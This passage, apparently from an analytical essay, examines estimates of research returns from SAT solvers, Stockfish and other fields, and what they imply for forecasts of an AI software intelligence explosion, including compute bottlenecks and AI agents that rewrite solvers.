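Computer chess offers a way to check this. Stockfish is an open-source chess program whose developers regularly measure how much stronger each new version is. Erdil and colleagues converted these gains in playing strength into equivalent savings in computation, which gave them 255 data points. As their measure of research input, they used the number of tests run each day on Fishtest, where developers try out proposed changes.

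Stockfish has enough data to fit the Jones law directly, without priors. The fit gives an r of 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, and a λ of 0.39. The naive method divides efficiency growth of 55% a year by testing growth of 23% a year, which gives an r of 2.4. That is nearly three times the fitted value, and it wrongly puts Stockfish above the threshold.

With an r of 0.83, testing that grows by 23% a year can sustain efficiency growth of only about 19% a year. The rest of the 55% has to come from early gains that were easier to find, or from irregular jumps such as the one in 2020, when Stockfish began to evaluate positions with a small neural network. The naive method treats the full 55% as the normal return on more testing.

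SAT solvers may have a similar history, since the period in the estimate includes the rapid progress that followed the arrival of CDCL. If that early progress raised the average, the naive estimate is too high for SAT as well. Dividing it by the same factor as for Stockfish would give an r of 1.4, though there's no reason why the factor should be the same. A yearly series of solver efficiency could show whether the early progress raised the average, but Erdil and colleagues had only the average.

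The table gives their results for all five fields. The range is a 90% interval except for Stockfish.

| Field | Growth in efficiency | r | Range | Naive estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT solvers | doubles in 2 years | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 | 4.17 |
| Reinforcement learning | doubles in 11 months | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 | 1.66 |
| Computer vision | doubles in 9 months | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 | 1.45 |
| Linear programming | doubles in 6.3 years | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 | 1.51 |
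| Stockfish | 55% a year | 0.83 | standard error 0.15 | 2.4 |

Linear programming, a method for finding the best solution under linear constraints, is the most useful comparison for SAT. In both fields, people write solvers for a well-defined mathematical problem. The naive estimates imply that the number of authors grew at similar rates, 7.3% a year in linear programming and 8.3% in SAT, so the large gap between the two values of r comes almost entirely from the doubling times. The linear programming doubling time is based on a ninefold speedup over 20 years, reported in a study of the solvers, while the SAT doubling time is taken from Moore's law.

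Epoch AI gives more weight to Stockfish than to the other four fields because its data are the best, but the Stockfish result has weaknesses too. The estimate is little more than one standard error below the threshold of 1. Test counts measure computing activity more than human effort. The data reject λ = 0 (p = 0.004), but a model that includes the number of tests predicts later progress only slightly better than one that ignores it.

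Progress may also affect effort, which makes it harder to estimate how much effort affects progress. Developers may run more tests when a program is improving quickly, and researchers may move into a field because it looks promising. Economists usually deal with this by finding a factor that changes effort but has no other influence on progress. Erdil and colleagues looked for such a factor for Stockfish and found no convincing one.

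For SAT the problem is at least as serious, because the success of CDCL may well have drawn people into the field. In the extreme case, where faster solvers attracted authors and the extra authors contributed nothing, the two growth rates would be unchanged and the naive estimate would still be 4.17, but it would reflect only how author numbers respond to progress.

### Later estimates leave out SAT

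Ho and Whitfill applied the same Bayesian method to computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, using the number of published papers as the input. Chan and colleagues report that the resulting central estimates of r are between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90% interval excludes 1 only for language models, where it runs from 1.07 to 3.21. Ho and Whitfill did not re-estimate SAT solvers, so their work doesn't test the two-year doubling.

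They also tried an input measure that includes computing power, based on OpenAI's growth since late 2022. They estimated continuously compounded growth of 130% a year for computing power, 85% for staff and 110% for the efficiency of training language models. They weighted computing power at about two-thirds, in line with its estimated share of research spending. These numbers imply an r of about 0.96. If the computing power for experiments then stopped growing, the returns that matter for an explosion would be a third of r, and all their estimates, including those based on paper counts, would fall below 1.

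## What the estimate can tell forecasters of AI progress

Forecasters of AI progress cite the SAT estimate but hardly use it. Epoch AI gives more weight to the estimate for Stockfish, a chess engine. Tom Davidson's 2023 report on takeoff speeds, which modelled hardware and software progress together, came out a year before Erdil and colleagues published their SAT estimate. Davidson has since co-written two forecasts that mention SAT, but both start from estimates for computer vision.

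### Forecasts that start from computer vision

Eth and Davidson, in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), list the values of r for all five fields. They consider the 1.4 for computer vision more relevant to advanced AI than the 3.5 for SAT or any of the other three. They also roughly estimate r for algorithms in general. A survey of many families of algorithms found a median efficiency gain of 28% a year on large problems, while US programming jobs and computer science degrees grew by about 7% a year, which gives an r of about 4.

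That seems to support the high value for SAT, but the median is fragile because it lies just above the close to half of surveyed families that hardly improved. SAT is among the families that did improve, and forecasters look at it partly because of its record of progress. Anyone who picks a field for that reason will tend to find a high r.

Eth and Davidson's best guess for r in AI is about 1 to 4. They think the efficiency data miss gains from new abilities and from improvements made after the main training run, each of which could double the true value. Doubling 1.4 once gives 2.8 and doubling it twice gives 5.6, so their range would look much the same without SAT. They then lower this range to about 0.5–2 because hardware would stay fixed in a software intelligence explosion. They conclude that such an explosion is "at least decently likely" if people don't intervene.

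Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, make the adjustments one at a time:

| Adjustment | Change | r |
|---|---|---|
| Training efficiency in computer vision | starting value | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also makes models more capable | × 2 | 2.8 |
| Fine-tuning, prompting and tools add further gains | × 1.45 | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | × 0.75 | 3 |
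| Researchers get no new scales of hardware to exploit | × 9/16 | 1.7 |
| Returns worsen before AI automates the research | − 0.5 | 1.2 |

The 9/16 is the ratio of two estimates of how long efficiency in image recognition took to double. Epoch found 9 months, while OpenAI, which held the level of performance fixed, found 16. For the last step, Davidson and Houlden assume that r falls evenly to zero as software approaches its limits, ten orders of magnitude away, and that software will advance about three of those ten by 2030.

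They put r between 0.4 and 3.6, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, which gives a 58% chance that it exceeds 1. Their model also includes the initial boost from automation and the distance to the limits of software. It gives about a 60% chance that a software intelligence explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into one. They call it a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in the specific numbers.

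SAT appears only in a footnote, which mistakenly splits "Boolean satisfiability problem solvers" into two fields, with an r of 1.6 for "Boolean satisfiability" and 3.5 for "problem solvers". The 1.6 is actually the value for reinforcement learning. The error doesn't affect the forecast, because none of the model's parameters depends on SAT.

### Running time, experiments and new abilities

Solvers have one advantage over computer vision as a comparison. Solver speed measures the compute needed to run a program, which is what matters in the feedback loop, while the computer vision estimate of 1.4 is based on the compute needed to train a model. Gains in the two can differ a lot. If researchers halve the size of a language model with no loss of quality, running it takes half as much compute, but training it takes a quarter as much, because a smaller model also needs less data. Davidson and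 Houlden therefore estimate that a fourfold gain in training efficiency reduces the compute needed to run a model by a factor of two to four.

In an appendix, they calculate r for running costs alone. They lower 1.4 to about 1, then raise it to 1–2 to allow for techniques such as storing a model's numbers less precisely. They conclude that r is still fairly likely to exceed 1. But they omit the two hardware adjustments they used in their main calculation, which together multiply r by about 0.42. Including them would give a range of roughly 0.4–0.8, all below 1.

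The SAT estimate needs no conversion from training to running costs. As an illustration, applying the three downward adjustments in the table to 3.54 gives about 1.0. Starting from 2.5, which corresponds to solver efficiency doubling in a little over three years, gives 0.7. So if we count only speed, even the field with the highest estimate just reaches the threshold. Most of the case for r > 1 in AI comes from the upward adjustments, and solvers provide no evidence about those.

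The upward adjustment for new abilities is the largest in the table. A faster solver gives the same answer sooner, or gives an answer where an older one ran out of time. AI developers have mostly used efficiency gains to build more capable models instead of cheaper ones. Eth and Davidson point out that the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 caused far more excitement than GPT-3.5 Turbo, which did roughly the same work as GPT-3.5 at lower cost. A more capable AI researcher may be worth more than two copies of a less capable one, so an estimate based on running time alone may be too low for AI.

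Davidson and Houlden judge how much more from small machine-learning experiments and studies of human productivity. The experiments imply that doubling training efficiency is worth 1.7 doublings in the number of copies, and the productivity studies imply 2.5. Davidson and Houlden settle on 2. For larger gains, they quote a guess by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, that a millionfold increase in effective computing power, which combines hardware and software gains, might be worth a thousand times as many copies that think four times as fast and are significantly more capable. These conversions are speculative, and the forecast depends heavily on them. Without the two upward adjustments, the calculation in the table would end at about 0.4.

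Experiments also differ in how much computing power they need. Developers can test a change to a solver on one processor core, with a limit of 5,000 seconds per formula, while training a leading AI model can occupy a large data centre for months. Computing power is therefore probably a more important input in AI research than in solver research, and for that reason a value of r from SAT would be too high for AI.

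### When only labour grows

The formula behind this objection splits research input into two parts:

I = L^α · C^(1−α)

L is research labour, C is the computing power available for experiments, and α (alpha) is the weight of labour, between 0 and 1. Once AI does the research, L grows in proportion to software efficiency A, while C stays fixed. The Jones law then becomes

(1/A)(dA/dt) = constant · A^(αλ−β)

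Progress accelerates only if αr exceeds 1, where α is the weight on labour and r is λ/β. Ho and Whitfill set α to one third, which cuts r threefold, so r has to be above 3. Of the five fields that Erdil and colleagues studied, only SAT has a median above 3. Dividing its estimate by three gives a median of 1.18 and an interval of 0.43 to 2.30. The interval now includes values below 1, so a slowdown is no longer ruled out.

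Even a threefold cut may be too small for estimates that measure research input by counting people, because extra computing power helped to produce the progress attributed to those people. If labour has weight α and computing power grew k times as fast as labour, the right multiplier for such an estimate is α/(α + (1−α)k). The multiplier is one third when α is one third and the growth rates are equal. In Ho and Whitfill's figures for OpenAI, computing power grew about 1.5 times as fast as staff, which lowers the multiplier to one quarter for the same α.

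Eth and Davidson reply that more efficient software also reduces the compute each experiment needs. If each experiment needs half as much, the same hardware can run twice as many. C then behaves as if it grew along with A, so research input is again proportional to A and the cut disappears. This works for experiments of a fixed size, such as training a model as large as GPT-3, but not for experiments that must be about as large as the newest models, because those use most of the hardware however efficient the software becomes.

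Davidson and Houlden use the same fact to defend a smaller cut. Researchers were never able to run more of these very large experiments as hardware grew, because the newest models grew with it. If such experiments matter most, extra computing power contributed less to past progress than those raising the objection assume.

Eth and Davidson also expect AI researchers to get more out of each experiment by catching bugs beforehand, stopping failed runs early and extrapolating from small models. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. Researchers could also turn to methods that need few large experiments, such as improving prompts and tools. These replies make a complete halt less likely, but they don't establish the value of α.

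The two sides disagree more about the starting value of r than about how much to cut it. Davidson and Houlden start at 4, and their two hardware adjustments reduce it to 1.7, a cut by a factor of 2.4. Ho and Whitfill cut by a factor of three, but from central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9. Dividing Davidson and Houlden's 4 by three would give 1.3, and the expected worsening of returns would lower that to about 0.9.

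Both calculations also assume that enough labour can always make up for a shortage of computing power, because in the formula research input keeps rising with L even if C never changes. If labour and computing power are poorer substitutes than that, fixed hardware limits how far research input can rise, however high r is for SAT or any other field.

### Why algorithms improve as fast as hardware

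Solver history can't settle whether software would improve as fast without better hardware, because researchers had better hardware almost every year. In 2013, just after Grace reported broadly similar gains from algorithms and hardware in her six areas, the economist Robin Hanson asked why the two gains should be similar. It isn't obvious why new ways of searching for a satisfying assignment should arrive at about the pace at which manufacturers shrink transistors.

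One possible explanation is that better hardware drives better algorithms. Faster machines let researchers run more tests and work on larger problems, for which nobody may yet have looked for good methods. Eth and Davidson describe this as picking the low-hanging fruit at each new scale of hardware. If so, algorithmic progress would slow once hardware stopped improving, and the historical r would overestimate r during a software intelligence explosion.

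Another explanation is that both fields grew because more people and money went into them. Similar rates of progress would then be partly a coincidence, and algorithms could keep improving on fixed hardware as long as research effort kept rising. Eth and Davidson cite Davidson's earlier estimate that r has been about 7 for computing hardware, or about 5 for graphics chips between 2006 and 2022, so a value of 1–4 for software doesn't surprise them. They warn, though, that the hardware figures may be somewhat too high.

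The similarity may also come from the choice of fields. Nearly half of the algorithm families in the survey hardly improved while hardware kept getting faster. That counts against a rule that better hardware produces better algorithms at the same rate, although better hardware may still be necessary for progress in the fields that do improve.

In the Time Leap Challenge, recent SAT solvers beat old ones even on a computer from 1999, so the new methods didn't need modern hardware to be useful. But developers may have needed modern hardware to find those methods, since they compared many variants on large collections of formulas. To find out, someone would have to trace how developers arrived at particular methods and how much testing that took. Eth and Davidson suggest a similar study of major advances in AI, such as the transformer, the design behind most language models.

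The SAT estimate of r can't help answer Hanson's question, because it assumes that solvers kept pace with Moore's law.

### AI agents as solver researchers

SATLUTION, the Claude-based system that Yu and colleagues used to rewrite solvers, is closer to the situation in the forecasts because AI did most of the research. It started from five existing solvers. In each of 70 rounds, it checked the new solver for wrong answers and then ran it on all 400 of the 2024 instances, which took about an hour on 800 processor nodes.

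People still set up the system. Yu and colleagues wrote the starting rules, the program that measured performance and part of the feedback on errors. In an early trial without the starting rules, 7 of 20 rounds failed and another 8 made the solver much worse. In the full run, the system discarded 11 versions that crashed on some instances, 4 that failed the correctness checks and 9 that were much slower.

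The best resulting solver beat the 2025 winner by 13 instances. Yu and colleagues say their knowledge of solver internals is limited, which makes the result more impressive. Language models evidently replaced much of the skilled labour that solver development used to need. Computing power was still necessary because every round ended with a full set of tests, which took an hour. Faster agents could have shortened the planning and coding but not the testing.

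The fastest gains came in the first 5 to 10 rounds, partly because the agents combined the strengths of the five original solvers. Progress then slowed, and the agents took about 50 rounds to overtake the 2025 winner on the 2024 instances. Under the Jones law, progress slows whenever effort stays constant, even if r is high, so the slowdown does not by itself imply low returns. With λ = 1, efficiency is proportional to cumulative effort raised to the power r.

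Estimating r would require knowing how much the 70 rounds added to the decades of human work already in the five solvers. With an r of 3.54, the expected speedup would be 3.6% if the rounds added 1% to that total, and about 90% if they added 20%. Nobody knows how many years of a researcher's time one round is equivalent to. Yu and colleagues also report solved instances and penalised average times, which don't translate directly into a gain in efficiency.

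The comparison with the 2025 winner is also less clear because language models helped to make that solver, AE-Kissat-MAB, which won overall. Yu and colleagues nevertheless call the winning solvers of 2025 "human-designed". In *A Self-Optimizing Framework for SAT Solvers via Population Evolution* (2025), Ding, Luo and colleagues report using DeepSeek-R1 to analyse strategies, ChatGPT-4.5 to propose new ones and Claude 3.7 to write the code. *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (2026) also lists the winner, alongside SATLUTION, as a solver improved with language models.

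The winning solver differed only slightly, mainly in one function, from a variant of Kissat, an existing solver. In the results from Codel and colleagues, it solved 173 satisfiable instances, against 163 for the runner-up, Kissat-public, and its penalised average time on them was about half as long. It solved slightly fewer unsatisfiable instances, 154 against 158. SATLUTION's lead of 13 instances is over this winning solver, which AI had helped to improve. Its lead over Kissat-public was 16.

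Other projects have used language models more narrowly. The system in *Automatically discovering heuristics in a complex SAT solver with large language models* (2025) rewrites selected functions to suit a particular set of formulas. Cheap AI labour could make such tailoring worthwhile for many more users. But a solver tailored to one company's formulas may be no faster on anyone else's, so these gains wouldn't necessarily raise the average efficiency used to estimate r.

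Language models can also build solvers from scratch. Janota and Olšák (2026) report in *LLM2SMT* that a coding agent wrote a complete solver for a richer kind of logic, with no human-written code, and that the solver was competitive on standard tests. *Can LLMs Build a MaxSAT Solver from Papers?* (2026) describes a solver for the related problem of satisfying as many clauses as possible, which language models built from published research with repeated human guidance. Both projects are evidence that AI can do skilled programming in this field, but they mostly reproduced known methods, and r concerns how hard it is to find better ones.

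Under the 2026 SAT Competition rules, AI-generated and AI-tuned solvers couldn't win the regular prizes. The regular main-track winner reported by SAtRes, satsuma-iter+kissat, combines Kissat with a tool that finds symmetries in a formula, so the solver needn't search equivalent cases twice. If entrants label their solvers accurately, researchers can use future results to compare human-made and AI-made solvers on the same instances and machines. To estimate r, they would also need records of the labour and computing power behind each entry.
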